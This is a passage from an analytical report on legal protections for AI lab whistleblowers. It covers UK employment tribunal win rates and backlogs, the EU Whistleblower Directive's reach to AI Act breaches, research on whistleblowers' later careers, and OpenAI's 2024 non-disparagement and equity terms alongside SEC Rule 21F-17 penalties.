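The rest face a long wait. Tribunals received 14,000 single claims between April and June 2026 and closed 6,100, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At the end of June, 70,000 were open, 51% more than a year earlier. At 6,100 a quarter, the tribunals would need nearly three years to clear that backlog even if nobody filed another claim. Some claimants wait more than two years for a hearing date, according to Linklaters' *Employment tribunal claims*.

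*Ms M Urbaityte v Collection Pot Limited* illustrates an ordinary wait for an Employment Tribunal hearing. Urbaityte worked for the company for seven and a half weeks and filed a whistleblowing claim in September 2024. She represented herself at a five-day hearing twenty months later, in May 2026, and lost.

### How one table gives win rates of 3% and 23%

In *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023), the barrister Joseph England set out the official outcomes for 1,961 whistleblowing claims in the year to March 2021.

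| Outcome, 2020–21 | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
| Withdrawn, including after a private settlement | 28% |
| Dismissed after the worker withdrew | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing or under rule 27 | 3% |
| Default judgment for the worker | 1% |
| Ended in some other way | 1% |

The 3% is the share of all claims that workers won at a hearing. It rises to 4% with default judgments, which tribunals can issue when an employer does not respond. Only 13% of claims were won or lost at a hearing, and workers won 23% of those, which is Joseph England's "approximately ¼". The published percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 27%.

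A third success rate is more useful to someone who expects the employer to fight. Judges struck out or dismissed another 13% of claims without a full hearing, which brings the share that ended in a contested ruling to 26%. Workers won 3% of all claims this way, or about 12% of the contested rulings.

Joseph England also estimates that about two thirds of claims settled. The table gives this estimate less support, because it does not separate workers who withdrew after a private settlement from those who gave up. The settlement rate was 33% if none of the withdrawals followed a settlement, and 72% if all of them did, including those that led to a formal dismissal. Two thirds is plausible, but it would mean that almost everyone who withdrew had settled.

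Grant Thornton sorted every outcome in the official statistics by whether it favoured the employee. On average, 38% of whistleblowing claims ended in the employee's favour between April 2014 and March 2021, compared with 42% of all employment claims. The 38% is close to the 37% total for wins, default judgments and Acas settlements in 2020–21, so it probably includes many settlements of unknown size.

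Whistleblowers do much worse at hearings than other claimants. Workers won 8% of all claims at a hearing and lost 5%, a win rate of about 62%. But that total includes simple claims for unpaid wages, which are much easier to prove than a manager's motive. Race discrimination claims are a fairer comparison because they also depend on motive. Workers won 3% of those at a hearing and lost 12%, a win rate of 20%. Employers may also be settling the stronger whistleblowing claims, which would produce the same selection effect as in the United States.

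### The report that none of 519 claims succeeded

The figures above are old because the official series stopped. A minister told the UK Parliament that publication of outcomes by type of claim ended in April 2021, when the tribunals moved to a temporary database, and that the government does not hold the figures for 2021 to 2023.

In 2026 Halborns, a firm that advises employers, wrote that none of 519 whistleblowing cases had succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26 (July to September 2025). Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising* gives the same figure but says there was no recorded success "at a full hearing". Neither article explains whether 519 is the number of claims filed or closed in the quarter.

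If workers filed 519 claims that summer, hardly any could have reached a full hearing by September, so zero wins would be uninformative. If the tribunals closed 519 claims, the 2020–21 rate would predict about 16 wins, and zero would be a sharp drop.

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2025) does not resolve this, because it gives no outcomes for whistleblowing claims. Its new breakdown by type of claim covers only single claims on the newer of two computer systems, so it would omit older claims on the other system, which had had more time to reach a hearing. The zero should not replace the earlier win rates until it is clear what the 519 includes.

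Win rates may nevertheless have fallen. Matt Wishart, an employment lawyer at Halborns, blames AI-assisted claims that read well but don't meet the legal test, and workers who mistake a personal grievance for whistleblowing. He also suspects that some people call their case whistleblowing because an ordinary unfair dismissal claim requires a minimum period of service. Wishart acts for employers, but if he is right, the win rate could drop sharply even if well-founded claims are no harder to win.

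### Who has a lawyer

The University of Greenwich's *Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal* avoids some of these problems because its researchers read the judgments. They coded 603 whistleblowing claims in England and Wales that reached at least a preliminary hearing between 2015 and 2018. Workers won 12%, the same rate as for contested rulings in 2020–21, although the Greenwich sample also includes some cases that later settled.

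In 247 of the 603 claims, the worker also alleged discrimination, most often over race, disability or sex. Only 4.5% of the whistleblowing claims in that group succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 17% for the others. A lab employee who believes her employer punished her both for a report and for her race may have good reason to bring both claims. But the tribunal would then have to consider two possible motives, and the employer can try to use each to cast doubt on the other.

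Workers who claimed discrimination were also less likely to have a lawyer.

| | With a discrimination claim | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Worker had a lawyer | 35.4% | 45.4% |
| Worker represented themselves | 45.3% | 39.0% |
| Employer had stronger representation | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Worker had stronger representation | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Claim filed late | 23.0% | 16.9% |

Employers had lawyers in about nine in ten of the cases involving race, disability or sex discrimination. Judges let only 15% of the late claims proceed.

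The researchers conclude that having a lawyer makes a worker more likely to win, and they call for legal aid for every claimant. The conclusion is reasonable, but the study does not show how large the effect is. Its table on representation and success mostly repeats the shares of workers who had lawyers. Lawyers also prefer to take strong cases, so their clients would win more often even if the lawyers didn't help. Most lab researchers could afford at least some legal advice, so the record of self-represented workers is a poor guide to their chances.

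### What claimants told the government's researchers

Grant Thornton gathered its evidence in late 2023, and the government published the study in July 2025. The researchers reviewed 67 earlier publications, ran six focus groups, and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, eight employers and 13 representatives of prescribed persons. They also tried to use an AI model to extract results from six years of tribunal judgments, but it made too many errors, so the study includes no new win rate.

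The sample over-represents people with bad experiences. Whistleblowing charities nominated many of the participants, and somebody whose manager fixed the problem and thanked them has little reason to contact one. Grant Thornton acknowledges this bias and draws no overall conclusion about whether the law works. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how claims go wrong than of how often they do.

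Cost came up repeatedly. Tribunals charge no fee, and one interviewee who went without a lawyer had no direct costs. Tribunals also rarely make the losing side pay the winner's legal bill, which protects workers who lose but means that those who win usually pay their own lawyers. Trevor Murray's legal fees came to nearly twice the rest of his 2017 award against UBS. A British claimant with a similar bill could win and still end up poorer.

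Some claimants described employers who postponed hearings, sent crates of documents late at night, or waited until just before the hearing to offer a settlement. Others said the short filing deadline forced them to sue while the company was still investigating their grievance, which turned a problem the company might have fixed into a legal fight. One accepted a settlement after learning that future employers could find tribunal judgments online.

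Winning a claim did not always help. One successful claimant, who had lost both job and career, spoke of "supposedly winning". Another said the employer kept blocking promotions after the judgment, and that there was no way to go back to the same judge.

Tribunals also decide only whether the employer mistreated the worker, and they cannot make the company deal with the danger she reported. A DeepMind employee could win compensation for her dismissal while the model she had warned about stayed on sale.

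### Awards and interim relief

Compensation for whistleblowing has no upper limit, which makes the law potentially valuable to highly paid AI researchers. Grant Thornton cites awards from £100,000 to more than £1 million, but reports that awards are often low. The Ministry of Justice has suspended its compensation data, so the typical amount cannot be checked against current official figures. A worker who proves a detriment can also receive money for injury to feelings, which is not available for unfair dismissal.

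Interim relief may be worth more than the final award to someone facing a two-year wait. A dismissed whistleblower can ask the tribunal to order her employer to take her back, or at least keep paying her, until the final hearing. The judge must think she has a "pretty good chance" of winning, which means well above even odds. If a researcher on £150,000 a year gets the order and her case takes twenty months, she receives £250,000, which she keeps even if she loses.

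A dismissed employee has only seven days to apply, with enough evidence to persuade a judge, and probably after the company has cut off her access to its documents. Participants in Grant Thornton's focus groups said that seven days was too short and that appeals delayed payments meant to be urgent. A lab employee who expects to be fired would need to talk to a lawyer beforehand.

### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

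The Act added sexual harassment to the list of protected subjects on April 6, 2026, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2026). This does little for people who report dangerous models. The filing deadline was due to rise from three months to six in October 2026, which would help them more because more workers could finish an internal grievance before suing. The seven-day limit for interim relief is separate.

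The Act's most useful change for lab staff is to ordinary unfair dismissal claims. Employees will need six months' service to bring one, down from two years, according to Peninsula's *Employment tribunal statistics for July to September 2025 released*. The new rule starts in January 2027, and the Act also removes the cap on compensation for these claims. The employer must show that it had a fair reason for the dismissal and acted reasonably, whether or not the employee blew the whistle.

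A DeepMind researcher with a year's service will then have a protection that her colleagues in California lack. Even if she cannot prove that her report was the reason for her dismissal, she may win because the company's stated reason was weak or its procedure unfair. Tenured federal employees in the United States have a similar protection.

### Whistleblower cases in 37 countries

Britain's low win rate is not unusual. For *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, Feinstein, Devine and colleagues (2021) looked for published retaliation decisions in 37 countries that had passed a national whistleblower law before 2018. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, ran the study with the International Bar Association. For most countries, the researchers counted every case they could find from the start of the law until 2019. Britain and the United States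 had so many cases that the researchers counted only one year's.

Whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases decided on the merits, or 21%. In England, Scotland and Wales they won 31 of 224 cases, or 13.8%, close to the Greenwich figure.

| Country | Cases counted | Won by the whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (one year) | 224 | 13.8% |
| South Africa | 33 | 21.2% |
| Japan | 22 | 4.5% |
| Serbia | 15 | 80% |
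| Romania | 6 | 100% |
| Norway | 1 | 100% |

The 21% is a weak estimate of how whistleblowers fare around the world. The researchers found no published decisions in 22 of the 37 countries, and only four countries had 30 or more. An empty record could mean that nobody used the law, that everyone settled, or that the courts did not publish their rulings. Israel has had a whistleblower law since 1997 but had no published cases. Canada had two, and the whistleblower lost both. It had so few because an official has to approve a case before it can go to the tribunal, and almost never did.

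The researchers also scored each law against 20 features they considered good practice. Whistleblowers did not reliably win more often in countries with higher scores. The United States scored 16, yet whistleblowers there usually lost, while Norway scored one and the only whistleblower studied there won. Norwegian workers already had strong protection under general employment law, which the score left out. A lab employee deciding where to report would learn more from a country's ordinary dismissal law and the speed of its courts than from these scores.

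### The EU's reversed burden of proof

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, also scored 16. It requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Under Article 21, once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the detriment was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

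This helps the worker at an earlier stage than the American contributing-factor test does. The engineer with the missed deadlines would not need any evidence that her report played a part in her dismissal. If the evidence about the company's motive were evenly balanced, she would win.

But the employer's task may be easier than in the United States, because the Directive does not require clear and convincing evidence. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. An American employer would lose on those odds, but a European one might win, depending on how national judges read "duly justified grounds". The wording of the Directive's preamble favours the worker, because under it the employer should show that the dismissal was "not linked in any way" to the report. A company with mixed motives would then lose even if the deadlines alone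 were a good enough reason.

The Directive also covers many people whom SB 53 and British law leave out. It protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees, as long as they learned of the breach through work. They can go to a public authority without telling the company first, and to the press if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger.

### Reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026

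The Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025, but until August 2026 the Directive protected people who used the channel only if their report also concerned a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

Much of report C can be reported as a breach of the AI Act. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. If a lab releases a model in Europe knowing that it gives expert help with a biological weapon, and doesn't adequately address the risk, an employee can report a probable breach of that duty. Similarly broad rules protect nuclear workers in the United States. Coverage is weaker for a model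 that the lab uses only internally, because many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market.

A researcher in Dublin or Paris would bring a retaliation claim in the national courts. One in London would have to use British law, which recognises a breach of the AI Act as a breach of a legal obligation but does not reverse the burden of proof in the way Irish and French law do. The AI Office is not a British prescribed person, so her report to it would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to journalists.

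There is little evidence that the Directive works. Many governments adopted it late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany, which had to pay €34 million. Member states send the Commission any figures they have on reports and investigations, but the Directive does not require them to count how many retaliation claims succeed.

In *Whistleblower protection in 2026*, an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, Terracol (2026) credits the Directive with real legal reform but argues that enforcement is now the main obstacle in many countries. She describes an Italian police officer whose employer disciplined him and gave him lesser duties after he reported wrongdoing. A court eventually recognised this as retaliation, but he needed the group's help to get that far.

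The Law Society of Ireland's *RDJ seeing rise in 'whistleblower' claims* (2025) reports that lawyers at the firm RDJ have seen a "notable increase" in whistleblowing claims in Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters. Some of the claims come from current employees. The increase may mean that workers trust the law more or that employers retaliate more often. RDJ gives no win rate for the claims.

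Serbia, which is outside the EU, is the closest thing to a test. Its law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the worker has shown that retaliation is probable, and Feinstein and colleagues found that whistleblowers there won 12 of 15 cases. That rate is far above Britain's, but 15 cases is a very small sample, and Serbia also requires special training for the judges who hear such cases. The AI Act protections had been in force for only four months by December 2026, and a contested dismissal usually takes much longer to reach judgment.

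## What happens to whistleblowers' careers

Courts and agencies record how a retaliation claim ended, but they don't track whether the worker found another job or what it paid. A lab employee deciding whether to report a danger may care more about her job prospects than about the odds of winning a claim, since most claims fail or settle and even a strong one can take years.

Researchers disagree about how badly whistleblowers fare. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), the largest study, reports the mildest results. It draws on records of up to 1,168 employees who had sued over fraud against the US government. Just over half of those whose careers the researchers could trace moved to a job at least as good as their old one, and the estimated loss of income was 7% to 9%. Other researchers have interviewed whistleblowers who lost their savings,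 their health and any chance of working in their field again. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers found the people they studied.

### Employees who sued under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue a company on the government's behalf for cheating it. The court keeps the suit secret, or "under seal", while the Justice Department investigates, usually for about two years. The department can then join the case or leave the relator to pursue it alone. If the company pays, the relator gets 15% to 25% of the money when the department has joined and 25% to 30% when it hasn't.

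Dey and colleagues began with 5,138 suits that relators filed between 1994 and 2012, more than half of them about health spending. They found court documents for 1,926 suits and identified 1,635 employees among the relators. Their sample improves on earlier research by including failed suits as well as successful ones. But about 2,500 suits from the period were still under seal. Some relators had persuaded the judge to keep the case secret, typically because they still worked for the accused company, so the study misses some people who kept their jobs.

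The 1,168 employees are the ones the researchers could find in public records. Most of the findings about careers come from much smaller groups.

| What the researchers examined | People | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| How the employer responded | 897 who had first reported inside the company | The relators' own lawsuits |
| Later jobs | 89 who had worked for listed companies | Profiles on a professional networking site |
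| Finances and family life | 1,168 | Public records |
| The same, compared with colleagues | 86 relators and 86 colleagues | Public records |

### How often employers fired them

Dey and colleagues report that companies fired the employee in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in about a fifth. These figures understate how often employees were fired, because one employee could report several kinds of treatment and the researchers divided the count for each kind by the total number of responses (1,355) instead of the number of employees (897).

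| Treatment | Employees | Share of responses | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | 505 | 37% | 56% |
| Harassed | 219 | 16% | 24% |
| Threatened | 135 | 10% | 15% |
| Quit | 99 | 7% | 11% |
| Demoted | 82 | 6% | 9% |
| Suspended | 34 | 3% | 4% |
| No retaliation | 275 | 20% | 31% |

Companies fired more than half of these employees, and up to two thirds were fired or quit, but almost a third reported no retaliation. These accounts come from the relators' side of a lawsuit, so employers might dispute some of them. The relators also said that companies had ignored 61% of their internal reports and investigated only 6%.

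### Jobs and incomes afterwards

The 89 career profiles are the most encouraging part of the study. On average, these relators started a new job 1.1 years after leaving the accused company. The new job was better than the old one for 31%, equal for 21% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the remaining profiles had too little information to tell. The relators' most recent jobs began about eight years after the suit on average. By then, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost, but 42% had changed industry.

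Profiles of this kind probably make whistleblowers' career outcomes look better than they were. Someone who has retired early or given up looking for work has little reason to keep a profile. "Self-employed" can describe a thriving consultancy or a long gap between jobs, and a better title doesn't always bring better pay.

To estimate the effect on income, the researchers matched 86 of the relators with colleagues of similar age and position who had worked at the same company at the same time, then compared how each pair's circumstances changed. If a relator's income fell from $80,000 to $78,000 while her colleague's rose from $80,000 to $85,000, she would be earning $2,000 less than before, but probably $7,000 less than if she had kept quiet.

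By this measure, relators' incomes were 7.3% lower in the first year after the suit, 8.1% lower over five years and 8.6% lower over ten. The ten-year loss comes to about $6,500 a year. The loss shows up only in the comparison, because average income across all 1,168 relators was almost the same in the year before the suit ($75,592) as in the year after ($75,556).

The researchers had no salary data, so all of these figures are based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. An engineer who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no change, while one who took an equally good job in a cheaper city would show a loss. The finding that relators ended up in poorer neighbourhoods than their colleagues is fair evidence that reporting cost them money, but gives little indication of how much. People often put off moving for as long as they can, so the true average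 loss could be much larger than 8.6%.

With so few pairs, the first-year loss could plausibly be anything from 1% to 13%. The colleagues may also not have known about the fraud, and people who report fraud may differ from those who don't in ways that would affect their careers even if they had stayed silent.

Relators were also 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a court judgment or lien over money in the first year. The gap shrank to about two points over ten years. The researchers found no difference in bankruptcies, divorces or criminal records, though not every state publishes divorce filings. Public records also could not show depression or anxiety.

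In Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos's full results, the loss over ten years was 9.5% for rank-and-file employees and 7.8% for middle managers, who also had the clearest increase in judgments and liens. These results contradict *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, their summary of the study, which says that the costs fell mostly on rank-and-file employees and that middle managers escaped substantial ones. Senior executives showed no loss, but the study had only about six of them.

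Dey and colleagues argue that rewards make up for these losses. They estimate that a relator can expect about $140,000, by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. This estimate is probably too low, because the $3.8 million average already includes courts and years with no settlements, so the calculation counts the failures twice. The suits brought in a total of $18.3 billion, and a 20% share would average about $710,000 per suit.

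Neither average describes a typical relator, because only 27% of the employees' claims led to a settlement, and a relator whose suit recovers nothing gets no reward. Those who received money waited an average of four years.

### Three bleaker accounts

The sociologist Joyce Rothschild and her fellow researchers questioned 394 whistleblowers. Employers had fired, or forced to resign or retire, 69% of those who reported internally and 84% of those who reported to outsiders. Rothschild explained the 69% figure in an interview with Joshi (2005), *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*. People often cite that figure as the share of all whistleblowers who lose their jobs.

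Of the whistleblowers in her survey, 84% also said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety, 66% a severe financial decline, and 53% harm to their family relations.

Rothschild found her subjects through a helpline in Maryland. In the early 1990s, *Parade* magazine ran a short article that gave would-be whistleblowers the helpline's number. Nearly 1,000 people called, and the man who ran the helpline shared their numbers with her. Most people whose manager had fixed the problem would have had no reason to call.

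Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, interviewed 58 whistleblowers and surveyed 92 for a project that ran from 2016 to 2018. Only three of the 58 reported no problems with the cost of speaking up. Among the 92:

- employers had dismissed 63%, and another 28% had resigned
- those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average
- of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, 71% said that it had happened to them
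- of the 40 who gave their legal costs, ten had spent more than £100,000

Lost income and expenses averaged £216,987 per person. Of the sixty people who gave their earnings before and after the report, forty were earning less afterward, nine about the same, and eleven more.

The dismissal rate does not measure how often people lose their jobs for reporting, because the researchers accepted only people who had left or changed roles after making a report. They found many of them through advocacy groups. Kenny and colleagues suggest that such people may have had more support than most, so the survey would understate the usual harm. It may understate the harm to people who lost their jobs and had nobody to turn to, but it is less likely to do so for whistleblowers in general, since people seldom go to an advocacy group unless something has gone wrong.

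The third account covers relators who won, so recruitment through helplines and advocacy groups can't explain its findings. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 relators in 17 cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them. These relators received a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees.

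Most of the whistleblowers still felt the money had not been worth the personal cost. Of the 22 who had worked for the accused companies, 18 said their employer had pressured them, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. One sold his home, had his cars repossessed and lost his retirement savings while he waited for the case to end. The cases took 4.9 years on average.

Only two of the 22 worked in the pharmaceutical industry afterwards. Five described being blackballed. One was about to become a company's national trainer when a vice president had security escort him from the room. Some of the others may have left because they no longer needed a salary. Even so, 22 of the 26 relators felt that what they had done was important.

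### Why the accounts disagree

The studies agree more closely about job loss than their reputations suggest. In the largest study, up to 67% of relators, counted by person, lost or left their jobs, close to Rothschild's 69% for internal whistleblowers.

| Study | Who the researchers counted | Job loss | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who reported internally and then sued, whether or not they won | 56% fired, 11% quit | 52% of 89 had an equal or better next job |
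| Rothschild | Callers to a support service | 69% of internal and 84% of external whistleblowers | 66% reported severe financial decline |
| Kenny and colleagues | People who left or changed roles after reporting | 63% dismissed, 28% resigned | 33% of 60 earned as much as before, or more |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 drug company insiders who won money | Five reported losing their jobs | Two still worked in the industry |

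Both high figures probably overstate the danger to an employee who is considering raising a concern. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers fire 100 of them. If 60 of those 100 call a helpline, and 30 of the other 900 do, two thirds of the callers will have lost their jobs, although the risk was only 10%. Lawsuits select people in a similar way. Only six of the 26 pharmaceutical relators had set out to file a False Claims Act suit. The rest came to it indirectly, for example by seeing a lawyer about unfair treatment at work, so a dismissal can lead to a lawsuit as well as result from one.

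A survey of a whole workforce avoids this problem. The business magazine CFO describes a survey of 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit, 37% of whom had reported wrongdoing in the previous year. The retaliation they described was mostly less drastic than dismissal. According to INFORMS, which published the research, it included poor performance appraisals (15% of those who reported retaliation), closer scrutiny by managers (14%) and colleagues who stopped socialising with them (11%). But a survey of current staff cannot reach anyone the employer has already fired.

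The studies disagree mainly about what happens after the job loss. Dey and colleagues studied people with an online career profile, and averaged those who recovered quickly with those who never did. Kenny and colleagues studied people who were still dealing with the consequences, some of whom had spent thousands of hours on their cases. Quick recovery and lasting harm are both common enough that an average loss of 8.6% is a poor guide to what any one person should expect. Someone who reports a danger and loses her job might be working again within a year at similar pay, or might never return to her field, and none of these studies gives reliable odds.

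### Getting hired again

A whistleblower can bring a retaliation claim against a former employer that tells other companies not to hire her, but she has much less protection if a prospective employer finds her lawsuit online and decides on its own not to call her back. Eisenstadt and Pacella, two employment law scholars, examined whether whistleblower statutes cover the second situation. According to Temple University's *Are Whistleblowers in Legal Danger?*, three out of four statutes do not protect people from prejudice by future employers. Eisenstadt considers fear of being shut out of an industry one of the main reasons people stay silent.

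Britain has a similar gap. As the whistleblowing charity Protect explains in *Job Applicants*, the law forbids employers to blacklist people for belonging to a trade union, but no comparable rule protects whistleblowers who apply for jobs. The exception is the National Health Service, where rules have forbidden employers to discriminate against such applicants since 2018. Those rules would not protect a researcher who reported a danger at Google DeepMind in London and then applied to a rival's office there.

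A ban on refusing to hire whistleblowers would be hard to enforce, because a rejected applicant usually knows only that somebody else got the job. A dismissed employee has more evidence to work with, since she can compare her treatment before and after she reported and ask for her manager's emails.

Employers may have selfish reasons to reject whistleblowers even if they don't consider them disloyal. *Labor Market Chances of Whistleblowers* (Mir Djawadi and Nieken, 2019) examines what might drive this kind of discrimination. *Whistle-Blowing and the Incentive to Hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which employers sometimes pass over a more productive applicant for one who seems less likely to report them. The model shows how this choice could make sense for a company, but it doesn't measure how often companies make it.

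Being investigated can also hurt a whistleblower's job prospects. *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment* (Viscusi 2026) reports an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample. Participants strongly resisted calling back applicants whose employers had investigated them for misconduct, even when the investigation had found none. The applicants were not whistleblowers, but an employer can respond to a report by investigating the person who made it. A lab that accused a researcher of leaking could damage her prospects even if it later cleared her.

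Some whistleblowers rebuild their careers. In *Whistleblowing as a Career Crisis*, Hennequin (2023) traced the paths of 11 French whistleblowers who had lost their jobs in retaliation. After a period of standstill, they reassessed what they wanted, then looked for work and settled into it. She found that they faced problems beyond those of ordinary job loss, including isolation, a damaged reputation and a loss of trust in business.

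### How AI researchers' careers differ

AI researchers have scarce skills, so most could probably find well-paid work sooner than the rank-and-file relators, who took 1.4 years on average. Many also earn enough that their savings would cover a long search.

AI lab whistleblowers may find it much harder to get the same kind of work again. A nurse who reports false billing can apply to thousands of other hospitals and clinics, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. People move between these companies and often know one another, so a few private conversations could have the same effect as a blacklist. Nearly all of the pharmaceutical relators left their industry, even though it had far more employers. A researcher who tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities might find a good job at a university or a bank but lose access to those models.

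The six senior executives in the largest study had a similar problem. They found their next positions almost immediately, but none was clearly as good as the one they had left, and three became self-employed. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but this outcome is what one would expect for workers whose jobs exist at only a few companies.

A rival lab might welcome someone who had reported a competitor's carelessness, especially if it wanted a reputation for safety, but it might also worry that she would report its own. Her chances of being hired would probably depend on what she had disclosed and to whom. An engineer who took a documented safety problem to a regulator should find it easier to get hired than one who gave internal papers to a newspaper, even if both had acted for good reasons.

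Back pay would do little for a researcher who moved from a lab to a bank at the same salary, even if she wanted to stay in her field. Most lab whistleblowers also could not count on a reward. A lab employee could become a relator if the company had lied to win a government contract, and the SEC pays for some information about breaches of securities law. These programmes cover both halves of report A but not report C.

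Unvested equity may be the largest loss. Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep them. Suppose a researcher has a salary of $300,000 and a grant of shares worth $1.6 million that vests evenly over four years. If the lab fires her after one year, she loses $1.2 million in unvested shares, which is four times her annual salary. If she starts a new job at the same salary a month later and never moves house, Dey and colleagues' method, which uses neighbourhood figures, would record no change.

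A whistleblower who loses unvested shares along with her job might get shares from a new employer, which would reduce her loss. If she didn't, she would have to persuade a judge to include the lost shares in her compensation, and the value of shares in a private company is hard to prove. She would normally keep her vested shares, although OpenAI's exit terms once put even those at risk.

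## Exit agreements, equity and private arbitration

A lab employee who loses her job normally forfeits only her unvested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Disputes over such agreements rarely appear in court or agency records. Someone who keeps the promise makes no report and so suffers no retaliation, and someone who has agreed to private arbitration may bring a claim that never reaches a court.

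### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit papers combined two common clauses: a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported on May 17, 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024) that OpenAI's version barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

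According to Zvi's blog post *OpenAI* (2024), the company had made such threats for years. It gave departing employees short deadlines and also threatened their ability to sell their shares. OpenAI is not listed on an exchange, so a former employee who can't take part in the sales it permits may never be able to cash in shares worth millions on paper. The secrecy clause stopped people who signed from warning those who left after them.

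Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's article. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

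Publicity led OpenAI to promise within six days not to enforce the agreements' terms, although no judge or agency had ruled on them. A lawsuit might not have achieved that even after several years. But the publicity depended on an employee willing to risk a fortune and a journalist who had seen the documents. It also didn't change the law, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that OpenAI's promise does nothing to stop another lab from writing similar terms.

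In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. That is the problem with report C, in which a lab does something dangerous but legal. They asked the labs for four commitments:

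- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that lets staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

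*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits the letter with ending OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. The dates don't support this, because the company had released most former staff from those terms before the letter appeared. The letter's fourth request would have given American employees a right that few US whistleblower laws provide. For example, the auditors whom Boeing fired for talking to a newspaper had no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley.

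### Which terms the law already overrides

Some of what OpenAI asked its staff to sign was probably unenforceable from the start. Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) has forbidden anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

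The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement saying they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC penalised KBR for the wording, although it knew of nobody the statement had silenced. Some later penalties were much larger.

| Company | Year | Penalty | What the company's agreements did |
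|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | $130,000 | Required legal approval before witnesses discussed an investigation |
| Monolith Resources (private) | 2023 | $225,000 | Made departing staff give up SEC whistleblower rewards |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | $10 million | Barred staff from disclosing confidential information, with no exception for the SEC |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | $18 million | Stopped clients who had settled with the firm from approaching the SEC |

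These penalties go to the government, so an employee who stayed silent for years gets nothing from them. Even the largest would be trivial for a company as valuable as OpenAI. But the rule gives an employee a good answer if a lab threatens to sue her for contacting the SEC.

In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company had broken this rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that OpenAI had imposed harsh non-disparagement clauses, made staff give up whistleblower rewards, and required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The allegation about rewards closely resembles what Monolith did. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

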